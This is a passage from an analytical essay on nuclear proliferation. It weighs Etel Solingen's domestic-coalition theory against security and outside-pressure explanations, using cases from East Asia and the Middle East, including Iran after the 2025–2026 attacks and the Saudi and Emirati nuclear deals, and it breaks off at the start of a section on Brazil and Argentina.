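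Taiwan did not yield for good either. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with it in 1979 and ended their defence treaty a year later. In 1987 Taiwanese scientists secretly began to build another installation for separating plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, and in January 1988 he fled to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died within days. The United States told his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to stop the work and close the research reactor permanently, and Lee agreed.

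The Kuomintang governed Taiwan throughout these years, with much the same export strategy, so the ruling coalition cannot explain why nuclear weapons work stopped in 1977, resumed in the 1980s and stopped again in 1988. It stopped both times because the United States discovered it. The renewed work makes sense as a response to the loss of the defence treaty, though it was modest for a country that had just lost its only formal security guarantee. Solingen can fairly argue that a government set on having a bomb would have done more.

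### Japan's studies and its slow ratification

Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, declared in December 1967 that his country would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Between 1968 and 1970, however, a group of scholars wrote a secret two-part report for the cabinet's intelligence office on whether Japan should build them. They concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs but should not, because the weapons would be expensive, alarm the neighbours, isolate Japan diplomatically, and offer little protection to a small country whose people were crowded into a few cities. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* made the report public in 1994. According to Lanoszka, Yasuhiro Nakasone, a later prime minister, supervised another secret study when he ran the Defence Agency in the early 1970s.

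The scholars reached their conclusion without any American threat. They thought a bomb would do a trading country considerable harm and fail to make it safer, so their arguments fit both the coalition explanation and the security explanation.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Many politicians disliked a treaty that would rank Japan permanently below Britain and France, whose economies it was overtaking. The government also worried that inspections would hold back the civilian nuclear industry. It resolved the inspection problem early in 1975, when its negotiators obtained terms as good as those of Japan's European competitors. The industry then helped rally support for ratification. This is the clearest example in East Asia of a business interest influencing a nuclear decision, although the industry was protecting its own position more than Japan's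 trade as a whole.

Security mattered too. Nationalists in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked why Japan should give up the bomb for decades when the United States could leave the alliance at a year's notice. In Washington in April 1975, the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, obtained a renewed promise that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear as well as conventional attack. This won over some doubters, but the prime minister, Takeo Miki, was weak within his own party and needed another year to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through parliament.

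The United States did little to hurry him. Nixon had been lukewarm about the treaty and had even considered a Japanese bomb as a counterweight to the communist powers. Washington could have put pressure on Japan, which bought about 90 per cent of its uranium and enrichment services from America. But a trade war would have hurt both economies, and one of Nixon's officials advised against "bludgeoning" Japan with threats to its exports. When Carter objected in 1977 to a reprocessing plant at Tokai, the two governments agreed that Japan could run it for a two-year trial. South Korea had given up its smaller plant the year before.

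Solingen concedes that the American alliance, the governing party's growth strategy, public dislike of nuclear weapons and institutional limits together made a Japanese bomb very unlikely, and that several of these might have been enough alone. She singles out the growth strategy because, in her view, it linked the other causes and made the alliance attractive in the first place. The strategy dated back to Shigeru Yoshida, a postwar prime minister who relied on American protection so that Japan could spend its money and effort on the economy.

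Her best evidence is that Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when it trusted the United States least. If the alliance alone had held Japan back, its leaders should have moved towards the bomb then. Lanoszka replies that they did move slightly, by putting off ratification and expanding their centrifuge work, as a hedging government would. He accepts that domestic politics best explains when Japan ratified, but argues that Yoshida's strategy made sense only while American protection was believable. Public opinion may have been less of an obstacle than people often assume, since almost half of the respondents in a 1976 poll were uneasy that Japan had no nuclear weapons.

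### North Korea's self-reliance

North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, made self-reliance, or *juche*, the country's ruling doctrine after the Korean War. In 1961 he also signed defence treaties with the Soviet Union and China, and the Soviet Union supplied his first research reactor. Solingen stresses that Kim became interested in nuclear weapons early, when China had already fought a war to save his government and the Soviet Union's collapse was decades away. She argues that fear of losing these protectors therefore cannot have been his original reason, and points instead to the regime's use of self-reliance to justify its hold on power.

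Farago thinks that North Korea's self-reliance itself came from insecurity. Stalin had approved Kim's invasion of the South before the Korean War, but when the United Nations voted to resist it, he told his ambassador not to use the Soviet veto. Soviet military aid became adequate only towards the end of 1951, by which time the front had stopped moving. China cared more about keeping a friendly state on its border than about how much territory Kim controlled. The United States later placed nuclear weapons in South Korea. These experiences gave Kim good reason to want his own nuclear weapons.

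Farago's history explains why Kim distrusted his allies, but distrust does not by itself explain his closed economy. Park came to doubt the Americans after 1970, yet he continued to borrow and sell abroad while he sought a bomb. The political uses of self-reliance are a plausible further explanation for Kim's economic policy. That policy also left Western governments with little trade they could threaten to cut off in later bargaining.

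North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, soon after a feeble attempt to open its economy. Its position then worsened quickly as Moscow established relations with South Korea in 1990, Beijing did so in 1992, and both began to put trade ahead of their old ally. North Korea accepted inspections in January 1992, but the inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

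### The 1994 freeze

The crisis ended in October 1994 with a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and promised to dismantle it in stages. In return, the United States offered security assurances, better relations, fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to accept full inspections until a large part of the reactor project was complete.

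Farago argues that this shows security comes first. Kim Jong Il, who took over when his father died that July, made the deal even though the army opposed it and it meant relying on foreigners. But North Korea's chief negotiator had a reason to exaggerate the generals' objections, because he used them in bargaining. Farago also cites a CIA estimate that Kim had earlier resisted full inspections partly to convince the old guard that he could be trusted with the country. If the estimate is right, Kim's position at home influenced his nuclear policy even during a security crisis.

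In her 1994 article, finished before that October's deal, Solingen attributed the 1993 crisis to disappointed economic hopes. The United States, South Korea and Japan had held out the prospect of better economic ties, and when these did not follow, the few officials who favoured reform lost to the army and the nuclear establishment. Her account implies that a concrete offer might have brought a concession, and in October one did. But no liberalizing coalition had come to power in Pyongyang. The same inward-looking regime accepted the freeze after the Clinton administration had considered bombing its reactor site, so the deal looks more like a bargain made under pressure than a change of strategy.

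The freeze lasted about eight years. The reactors fell far behind schedule, each side suspected the other, and North Korea secretly turned to uranium enrichment with help from Pakistan. American officials confronted it about the enrichment in October 2002. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT. It tested its first weapon in 2006 and five more by 2017. Farago puts its arsenal at about 45 weapons.

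Solingen would expect an inward-looking government to break its promise, as North Korea did. But the United States was also late in delivering what it had promised, so nobody can say whether North Korea would have kept to a deal that Washington fully honoured.

### Kim Jong Un's two goals

In March 2013 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea would develop its economy and its nuclear forces at the same time. He argued that nuclear weapons would let the country hold down its other military spending. His government tolerated private markets, gave managers more freedom and opened special zones for foreign investors. This appears to contradict Solingen, because Kim wanted both economic growth and nuclear weapons.

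Her claim, though, is about growth through the world economy, and that kind of growth did conflict with nuclear weapons. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests by banning most of its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. The country's recorded exports fell by almost 90 percent in 2018, and few investors came to the zones. In 2019 Kim offered to close part of his main nuclear site in return for sanctions relief, but he would not give up the arsenal. The people who kept him in power evidently did not depend on exports enough to make him choose differently.

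Kim's policy shows that inward-looking leaders can promise growth and even mean it. A scholar who classified coalitions by their leaders' economic speeches would therefore put North Korea in the wrong group.

### Which explanation each case favours

South Korea's record suggests that Park began his programme because he doubted American protection, as the security explanation predicts, but gave up the French plant because the United States threatened something he needed. The case for outside pressure is stronger in Taiwan, where the government stopped each time the Americans caught it and started again in between. Solingen's theory helps explain why both governments found the threats hard to resist, but not when they started or stopped.

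Japan's restraint supports the coalition and security explanations about equally. It is evidence against the outside pressure explanation, because Japan faced little pressure. All three American allies depended on exports, but Japan was much harder to threaten, and only Japan kept a reprocessing plant. American pressure therefore seems to have determined how close to a bomb each country could stay. It cannot explain why Japan, which had the most freedom and the best laboratories, never tried to build one.

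The North Korean case supports Solingen's explanation over the simple view that a protector's guarantee removes the wish for a bomb. Nixon's opening to China in the early 1970s alarmed both Korean governments, and each had reason to fear that its protector would make a deal at its expense. Only the South could later be persuaded to give up its programme. But the South depended on the United States, and its government relied on exports. Neither was true of the North, so we cannot use the comparison to choose between Solingen's explanation and Miller's.

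## The Middle East: Egypt, Libya, Iraq, Iran, Israel and the Gulf states

Among the East Asian cases, only North Korea has a firmly inward-looking government, so Solingen's claims about such governments rest mostly on the Middle East. Solingen connects the pursuit of nuclear weapons in Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Libya with nationalist governments that kept their economies largely closed. But these countries also fought frequent wars, and some depended on oil exports, whatever their leaders thought of the world economy. Both facts make it harder to say why a government did or did not want nuclear weapons.

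### Egypt under Nasser and Sadat

Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led Egypt from 1954 to 1970, nationalised the banks and most large firms and protected them from imports. In 1961 his government started up a small Soviet-supplied research reactor. Israel's much larger reactor at Dimona had become public knowledge a few months earlier, and Nasser declared that Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel did. He never built a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and defeat by Israel in 1967 left little money for one. He signed the NPT in July 1968, although his economic policy had not changed. Egypt took more than twelve years to ratify it.

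His successor, Anwar Sadat, began to open the economy in 1974, the same year Egypt and Iran proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone. According to Solingen, he was also ready to accept inspections of all Egypt's nuclear facilities when the United States proposed to sell the country reactors that year. Pro-Soviet followers of Nasser, such as the politician Ali Sabri and the journalist Mohamed Heikal, still wanted a bomb. The disputes over the economy and nuclear weapons therefore divided Egyptians in a similar way, as her theory predicts.

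Solingen also argues that Sadat's need for foreign capital and technology helped persuade him to make peace with Israel in 1979, though she notes that the political scientist Shibley Telhami explains Egypt's motives differently. Sadat ratified the NPT in February 1981, though Israel had not joined it.

By then he had several other reasons to ratify. The peace treaty had removed the most likely cause of a major war. The United States was giving Egypt more than a billion dollars a year, and Western companies could more easily sell reactors to a member of the NPT. Egypt also had little to give up, because its one small reactor could not have made enough plutonium for a weapon soon enough to be useful.

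Sadat's offers of 1974 are better evidence for Solingen's explanation, because they came before the peace treaty and most of the aid. However, the proposed zone would have required Israel to disarm while Egypt gave up almost nothing, so a nationalist government could have proposed it too. Accepting full inspections would have been a real concession, but Sadat expected reactors in return. Egypt fits the coalition explanation, but it would be hard to find a year in which its economic strategy had changed and the other causes had not.

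### Why Libya gave up its programme in 2003

Muammar Qaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969, took control of the oil industry and later abolished most private trade. He ratified the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to acquire nuclear weapons. From 1997 he bought centrifuges and parts from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network later supplied a weapon design. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme and admit inspectors.

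Economic pressure on Libya began well before 2003. American sanctions had driven out the oil companies that knew Libya's fields best, and the United Nations added its own sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Qaddafi handed over two suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Martin Indyk, an American official who took part in secret talks with Libya that year, later said the Libyans were already willing to discuss giving up their unconventional weapons. In June 2003 Qaddafi appointed Shukri Ghanem, an economist who favoured privatisation, as prime minister.

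The Iraq war probably mattered too. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before American and British forces invaded Iraq to remove weapons it turned out not to have. In early October, American and British officials had the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. Libya then let American and British experts visit its weapons sites for the first time.

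The interception cannot explain Libya's approach seven months earlier, but it gave Qaddafi a good reason to stop hiding things. The invasion came too late to explain the contacts of 1999. Economic aims best explain the general direction of Libyan policy, while the war and the seized cargo help explain why Qaddafi completed the deal in 2003 and gave up everything.

Even so, the case is awkward for Solingen, because Libya made many of its nuclear purchases after 1999, when Qaddafi was already trying to bring back foreign investors. For several years he wanted both nuclear weapons and foreign investment. No new coalition had replaced him when Libya approached Britain, and Ghanem took office three months later. Libya does not fit Miller's account perfectly either. He describes it as outside American influence, yet it gave up its nuclear program to get American sanctions lifted. Like Sadat, Qaddafi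 seems to have acted in the hope of gaining trade and investment, as he had little American business left to lose.

He was also giving up less than the purchases suggest. Libya had never enriched a useful amount of uranium, and inspectors found much of the equipment still in its boxes.

### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Iraq's ruling Ba'ath party came close to Solingen's pure inward-looking type. She points to the state's dominance of the economy, the regime's rejection of the international economic order and of Egypt's peace with Israel, and its demands for high oil prices. A tentative economic opening did not go far, perhaps because the managers of state firms and the protected industries stood to lose. She regards the nuclear programme as the crowning symbol of a coalition that prized self-reliance. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969, but she distinguishes formal commitments like this from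 effective ones.

In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a large research reactor, Osirak, from France. Iraq's rivalry with Iran does not explain the purchase well, because the two countries had settled their main border dispute in the Algiers Agreement of March 1975. Farago notes that Iraq's economy and armed forces benefited greatly from the calm that followed. Saddam Hussein also tried to befriend the revolutionary government that took power in Tehran in 1979, and offered to help it join the Non-Aligned Movement. Iraq had a stronger military reason to want a bomb in its conflict with Israel, which it had fought and which already had nuclear weapons.

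Iran became a mortal danger to Saddam's regime only after he invaded in September 1980. By mid-1982 Iranian forces had driven the Iraqis back to the border, and Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, then ordered an invasion of Iraq to bring down the regime. In June 1981 Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The war and the Israeli raid came so close together that scholars cannot separate their effects, but the two events explain the programme's growth better than the regime's economic policy does, because that policy had hardly changed.

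The Iran-Iraq War also tests the idea that seeking nuclear weapons brings an economic penalty. Iraq depended on foreign support throughout the war. Farago describes how the Soviet Union and France armed it, Kuwait subsidised it, and Saudi Arabia held down the price of oil to reduce Iran's income. None of them stopped when Iraq began using chemical weapons, which Farago dates to 1984. Saddam therefore had little reason to expect that he would lose this support over a secret nuclear programme, and a government dominated by exporters might have felt just as safe.

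After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations banned nearly all trade with it. Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years, and the suffering of ordinary Iraqis did not make him cooperate fully with inspectors, as Solingen would expect of an inward-looking ruler. But military defeat and inspections ended the nuclear programme in the early 1990s without any change of ruling coalition. Solingen calls this an unusual case of forced disarmament, so it does not contradict her theory. It does show that outsiders can end an inward-looking government's nuclear programme if they are willing to go to war and then search the country.

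It is also unclear how well the word "coalition" fits the rule of Saddam Hussein, who had his rivals killed. Solingen attributes his survival in power to both repression and generous public spending. Repression lets a dictator disappoint many supporters without losing office, so in Iraq the interests of particular groups are weaker evidence of what the government would do than they are in Argentina or Israel.

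### Israel's bomb and its later economic opening

Israel began building Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and probably had its first usable weapons by 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature. Its economic policy at the start matched Solingen's expectations, since Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion favoured a strong state and protection for industry. Solingen identifies a small group around him as the programme's founders.

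The Israeli opponents of nuclear deterrence fit Solingen's theory less well. In the 1950s the parties that most firmly rejected deterrence were Mapam and Ahdut Avoda, two socialist parties based in the trade unions. Solingen explains that their supporters were pro-Soviet and disliked nuclear weapons, and that a bomb would have damaged relations with Moscow. Her explanation relies on domestic politics but has little to do with exports.

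Solingen's main example of nuclear restraint for economic reasons in Israel is Levi Eshkol, who became prime minister in 1963. He and his finance minister, Pinhas Sapir, began moving the country towards exports and advanced technology. Israel was relying more on foreign capital, which now came with more conditions. Solingen credits Eshkol with trying to rein in the nuclear programme, partly because it drew on money that nobody supervised. He accepted regular American visits to Dimona. Yet Israel completed its first weapons under Eshkol, on the eve of the 1967 war, so his economic plans may have made him more discreet but did not lead him to stop the programme.

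Israel later became an open economy. Shimon Peres designed the plan that ended runaway inflation in 1985, and exporters of software, electronics and arms became far more important than the protected industries of the 1950s. Israel still kept its nuclear arsenal. This is consistent with Solingen's theory, because giving up a finished weapon is harder than stopping a programme.

Solingen's contrast between Labour and Likud holds only in part. Labour's Yitzhak Rabin dismissed nuclear arms in 1974 as "mystical weapons", and Yigal Allon, another Labour leader, proposed talks on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1975. Likud's Menachem Begin bombed Osirak against the advice of Labour leaders who wanted more time for diplomacy. But Solingen lists Israel's 1980 vote for Egypt's zone proposal as part of Labour's record, though Begin had been in office for three years by then. Likud also carried out much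 of Israel's later economic reform, especially when Benjamin Netanyahu was finance minister from 2003 to 2005, without softening its nuclear policy. In Israel, the parties' views on territory and the Arab states seem to predict their nuclear policies better than their views on trade do.

The security explanation fits Israel better, since it was a small country that had fought its neighbours repeatedly and had no treaty ally. The outside-pressure explanation accounts for what happened next. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel as long as it neither tested nor declared its weapons. Israeli exporters have therefore never had to choose between the bomb and the American market. The Israeli case is little help in predicting how a liberalizing coalition would respond to a serious penalty for having nuclear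 weapons, but it shows that such a coalition can readily accept them when there is no such penalty.

### Iran's programme before and after the revolution

Iran's last shah was friendly to foreign business, and Solingen treats him as a liberalizer. He also started a very large nuclear power programme in 1974, and many people suspected that he wanted a bomb. His sponsorship of the proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East is some evidence that he did not, but Iran, like Egypt, would have given up little by joining it.

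Khomeini cut Iran's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution, which suggests that nationalism and distrust of foreign markets are not enough to create an interest in nuclear weapons. Farago recounts that Khomeini froze reactor contracts with German and French companies, cancelled an agreement for enriched fuel, and reduced research so sharply that many scientists left the country. Khomeini thought nuclear weapons were incompatible with the Islamic idea of a just war, but some of his colleagues disagreed. Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, who headed the judiciary, told his aides that Iran needed nuclear weapons despite the burden on the economy.

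Iran resumed nuclear work in 1984, under the same supreme leader and with an economy that was, if anything, more closed. The difference was the war with Iraq. Iran faced a coalition that included both superpowers, and few governments objected to Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Khan visited Iran secretly in 1986 and 1987 and sold it centrifuge designs and 400 centrifuges. In October 1988, shortly after the war ended, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guards that the world's moral teachings were "not very effective when war reaches a serious position".

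This is good evidence for the security explanation, though weaker for 1984 than for later years. Iran's first step was to ask a German company to finish two power reactors, which it could have wanted for electricity, and Rafsanjani's clearest statements about weapons came four years later. Electricity is a less plausible reason for the centrifuges, since Iran had no working power reactor to fuel.

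Rafsanjani also fits Solingen's argument poorly. Her 1994 article presents Rafsanjani, who became president in 1989, as the leader of the camp that wanted a more open economy. The merchants and moneylenders of Tehran's bazaar backed his attempts to reduce state control and expand trade with Europe and Asia. Yet he had met Khan in 1986 and had told followers in 1988 to acquire chemical, biological and radioactive weapons. In 1992 one of his vice-presidents said that Muslims "must cooperate to produce an atomic bomb". Rafsanjani denied that Iran had a weapons programme. Solingen suggests that the unresolved struggle between the two camps made Iranian nuclear policy unclear and unstable. It may have, but the split between the camps did not match the split over whether to get the bomb.

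### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped designing a weapon in 2003. Farago reports that Israeli officials are convinced it did not. If the Americans are right, both the coalition and the security explanations can account for the timing. Iran's president was Mohammad Khatami, a reformer who wanted better relations with the West, and the United States had just invaded neighboring Iraq. Iran expanded uranium enrichment, which it described as civilian, after 2005 under Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a populist who promised to share out the oil money.

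In June 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned to end Iran's isolation. Two years later, Iran signed an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. It would accept close inspection and limits on its nuclear programme for ten to fifteen years in return for relief from sanctions. For example, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Farago cites American estimates that Iran had been a few months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that the agreement lengthened this to a year.

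Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, suggest that the agreement may have been meant to encourage a shift towards the world economy that had only just begun. They think the fate of the programme depends largely on the balance between supporters and opponents of greater economic openness in Iran. Their article replies to a 2016 paper and does not discuss what happened to the agreement afterwards.

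The timing of Iran's nuclear talks partly supports the coalition explanation. Rouhani's government moved much faster than Ahmadinejad's and reached an interim deal in 2013, within four months of taking office. But Iranian and American officials had first met secretly in Oman in 2012, while Ahmadinejad was still president. By then, American and European sanctions had begun to reduce Iran's oil exports, which fell by roughly half. The sanctions seem to have led to the talks, and the 2013 election then produced a government with more to gain from finishing them. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say throughout, so Rouhani's coalition never fully controlled the decision.

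In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions. He objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and that it only delayed a confrontation. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it suspended the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. According to Farago, American officials later thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one to two weeks, though it would need several months to a year to master the other steps.

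The withdrawal hurt the advocates of economic opening. Rouhani had promised that nuclear limits would bring foreign investment, but the investors left. His opponents could say they had warned him. They won the parliamentary election of 2020, and that December parliament passed a law, over the government's objections, that required more enrichment and less inspection. They won the presidency in 2021. Solingen's theory predicts this outcome when the economic rewards for restraint disappear.

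The elections are imperfect evidence, because the authorities barred many reformist candidates and a large part of the public did not vote. The extra enrichment could also have been a way to bargain for sanctions relief. In 2024 Masoud Pezeshkian won the presidency after promising to negotiate with the West, so six years of renewed sanctions had not destroyed the appeal of economic opening.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

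In April 2025 the second Trump administration began talks with Iran, with Oman as mediator, while threatening to bomb the country if the talks failed. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered a 30-day process for restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and the sanctions returned in late September.

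A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). By June, Iran and the United States had an interim deal to end the war, but they disagreed at once about what it required. According to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted that they could come only after a final agreement. Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reports that Iran had kept inspectors away from those sites since the 2025 war and that the agency could not verify the enriched uranium stockpile. In The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*,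 Grossi called communication with Tehran "broken".

In July Grossi told Sputnik that the agency believed the enriched uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities. In late August the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that he saw some progress because contacts with Iran had identified the main nuclear questions. By November Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, and the Assembly of Experts wanted the authorities to consider leaving the NPT. As of early December 2026, Iran is still in the treaty and has not tested a weapon, but nobody outside the country can say with confidence what has happened to its uranium.

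It is too early to know which camp the attacks have helped more. They gave Iranians who distrust the West a powerful argument, since the first one came during negotiations. They also weakened exporters' and merchants' warnings of economic penalties, because a government that has already lost most of its trade and had its nuclear sites bombed has less to lose by building a weapon.

But the attacks showed that Iran's enemies could find and destroy its facilities, which makes a new attempt to build a bomb more dangerous. Iran did sign the interim deal, and its quarrel with Washington is partly about what it will get in return. That suggests that some of its leaders still want sanctions relief badly enough to bargain over the programme. The security explanation can account for both the refusal of inspections and the deal, since a government that fears another attack and wants to keep its options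 open might do both. To explain them with Solingen's theory, we would need evidence about who inside the government argued for each, and little of that is public.

### Why oil exports complicate the theory

Iran, Iraq and Libya all depended on exports, yet each sought the means to make nuclear weapons. The simplest version of the economic argument, that dependence on trade leads to nuclear restraint, implies that they should have been as cautious as South Korea.

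The political effect of losing exports depends on who earns the money. Suppose two countries each lose $10 billion of exports because of a weapons programme. In the first, thousands of private factories lose orders whether the government wants that or not, and their owners, workers and bankers all blame it. In the second, the exports are oil and the state owns the wells, so the treasury loses the money and the ruler can decide who bears the loss. He may protect most of the people who keep him in power, for instance by cutting food subsidies and sparing the army.

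Oil can weaken the penalty in two more ways. It brings in foreign currency that can pay for a nuclear programme, as it did in Iraq and Libya. Other countries also need oil, so they may hesitate to cut off a supplier. France was anxious to secure supplies when it sold Iraq the Osirak reactor soon after the oil shock of 1973. China continued to buy Iranian oil at a discount after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018.

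A country with one main export is vulnerable if its large buyers act together, as Iran was in 2012. Oil states may therefore respond to outside pressure even without a coalition of exporters that objects to the bomb. Libya's retreat in 2003 and Iran's in 2015 look more like responses to such pressure than like the process Solingen describes, although reformers in both countries also welcomed the result.

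Solingen and Malnight give a partial answer, arguing that trade openness does not reveal which coalition is in charge and that scholars have to judge the strength of each camp separately. Park Chung-hee chose export-led growth in 1964, when South Korea traded very little, and rising trade can also provoke a nationalist reaction. Trade openness is an even weaker guide in oil states, because if the price of oil doubles, exports will usually rise as a share of output even if no one in the government has changed their views.

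The other usual signs of a liberalizing coalition also work badly in the Gulf. In 1994 Solingen placed the Gulf states' oil industries among the liberalizing coalitions because they favoured open markets, worked with international financial institutions and supported the Arab-Israeli peace process. But in most of these monarchies, as in Iraq at the time, the state owns the oil and employs a large share of the citizens who have jobs. The monarchies differed from Iraq mainly in their attitude to Western governments and banks and to Israel. A country's attitude to Western governments is closely tied to its security policy, so using it to classify oil states makes it hard to test the coalition explanation against the other two.

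### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich monarchies that sell oil, invest abroad and rely on American military protection. Neither has a known weapons programme, but they have followed different policies on enrichment, the technology that would bring them closest to a bomb.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agreement with the United States | 2009 | Signed July 2026; expected to take effect in December |
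| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study |
| Additional Protocol | In force | Not required |
| Power reactors | Four working | Two planned |

The Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, in a deal that American officials came to call the "gold standard". They had good commercial reasons. They wanted reactors quickly, and fuel was cheaper to buy than to make. Dubai's economy depends on shipping, finance and tourism, and therefore on foreign confidence. It also needed to repair its reputation after Khan's network used companies there to ship centrifuge parts to Libya. Dubai is about as close as the Gulf comes to Solingen's liberalizing coalition, so the Emirates fit her theory fairly well.

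Saudi Arabia refused the same terms for more than a decade. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, talks broke down earlier because Washington insisted that the kingdom legally renounce enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) quotes the energy minister, who said in 2023 that the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and export fuel. The economic case for this is weak. An international survey found that Saudi uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

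Saudi leaders have also cited Iran as a reason to keep the nuclear option open. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports both this statement and the official Saudi position that the country's nuclear plans are peaceful. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that the kingdom has broken its NPT obligations. Saudi policy looks like the early stage of hedging.

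The agreement of July 2026 gives Saudi Arabia much of what it wanted. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as a multi-billion-dollar partnership that will open the Saudi market to American companies. The Arms Control Association has analysed the text, under which the two governments will study whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If they then agree in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a further study. The United States has never transferred this technology to a state without nuclear weapons. News reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would run and Saudis could not enter, but the details may be in two confidential letters.

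Inspection in Saudi Arabia will be narrower than in the Emirates. A special agreement gives the IAEA short-notice access to sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate, but it does not appear to cover undeclared sites elsewhere, where a secret programme would be. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other countries may now also ask for enrichment and reject the Additional Protocol.

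Trump has added to the confusion by insisting that there will be no enrichment on Saudi soil, although the agreement allows it, as the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026) points out. He also said that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, which the text does not require. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect later in December, but added that the new Congress, in which the Democrats will control both chambers, could still obstruct it.

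Fear of Iran cannot by itself explain why Saudi Arabia and the Emirates chose differently, because the Emirates lie closer to Iran and have a territorial dispute with it. Nor can dependence on the United States, since both countries depend on it. Saudi Arabia did have more bargaining power, because it is a much larger customer and had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. This fits Gheorghe's argument that suppliers relax their conditions when they compete. But the Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would have supplied enrichment technology, so Washington may have conceded more than it needed to.

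The Saudi crown prince has been opening the economy to foreign investors and tourists since 2016, yet he remains interested in uranium enrichment, which is troubling for Solingen's theory. She could answer that enriching uranium is not the same as building a bomb, and that her theory makes an exception for a liberalizing state whose inward-looking neighbour seeks nuclear weapons. She could also point out that the Saudi plan carries no economic penalty, because the United States is rewarding it with a trade agreement. All of this is true, but it means that the Saudi case will not be a test of her theory unless the kingdom goes further and foreign governments object.

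The danger from Iran has meanwhile grown for the whole Gulf. Iran attacked almost every country in the region during the 2026 war, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* predicts that many of them will conclude that they need their own nuclear deterrent.

The Emirates may soon provide a better test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), their 2009 agreement with the United States permits a revision if a neighbour gets more permissive terms. If that happens and they keep the agreement unchanged, their restraint probably reflects what their own economy needs. If they ask for enrichment, their restraint will look more like a condition that Washington set for supplying reactors in 2009.

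## Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, India and Pakistan as tests of the theory

Unlike the Gulf monarchies, Argentina and Brazil had no dangerous neighbour that could explain an interest in nuclear weapons. This makes them useful tests of Solingen's theory, because changes in military threats cannot explain the changes in their nuclear policies. South Africa, India and Pakistan faced more serious threats, and all three built weapons.

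### Brazil and Argentina before 1980

In the early 1950s President Getúlio Vargas restricted foreign investment in Brazil and tried to create an independent nuclear industry. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who ran the national research council, tried to buy three uranium centrifuges from West Germany. Solingen recounts that after Vargas died in 1954, his successor, João Café Filho, set out to attract foreign investors. He dismissed the admiral and let the United States take over uranium research and mining for two years. Vargas's old supporters then helped elect Juscelino Kubitschek, who created a national nuclear commission after a parliamentary inquiry called for independence from Washington.

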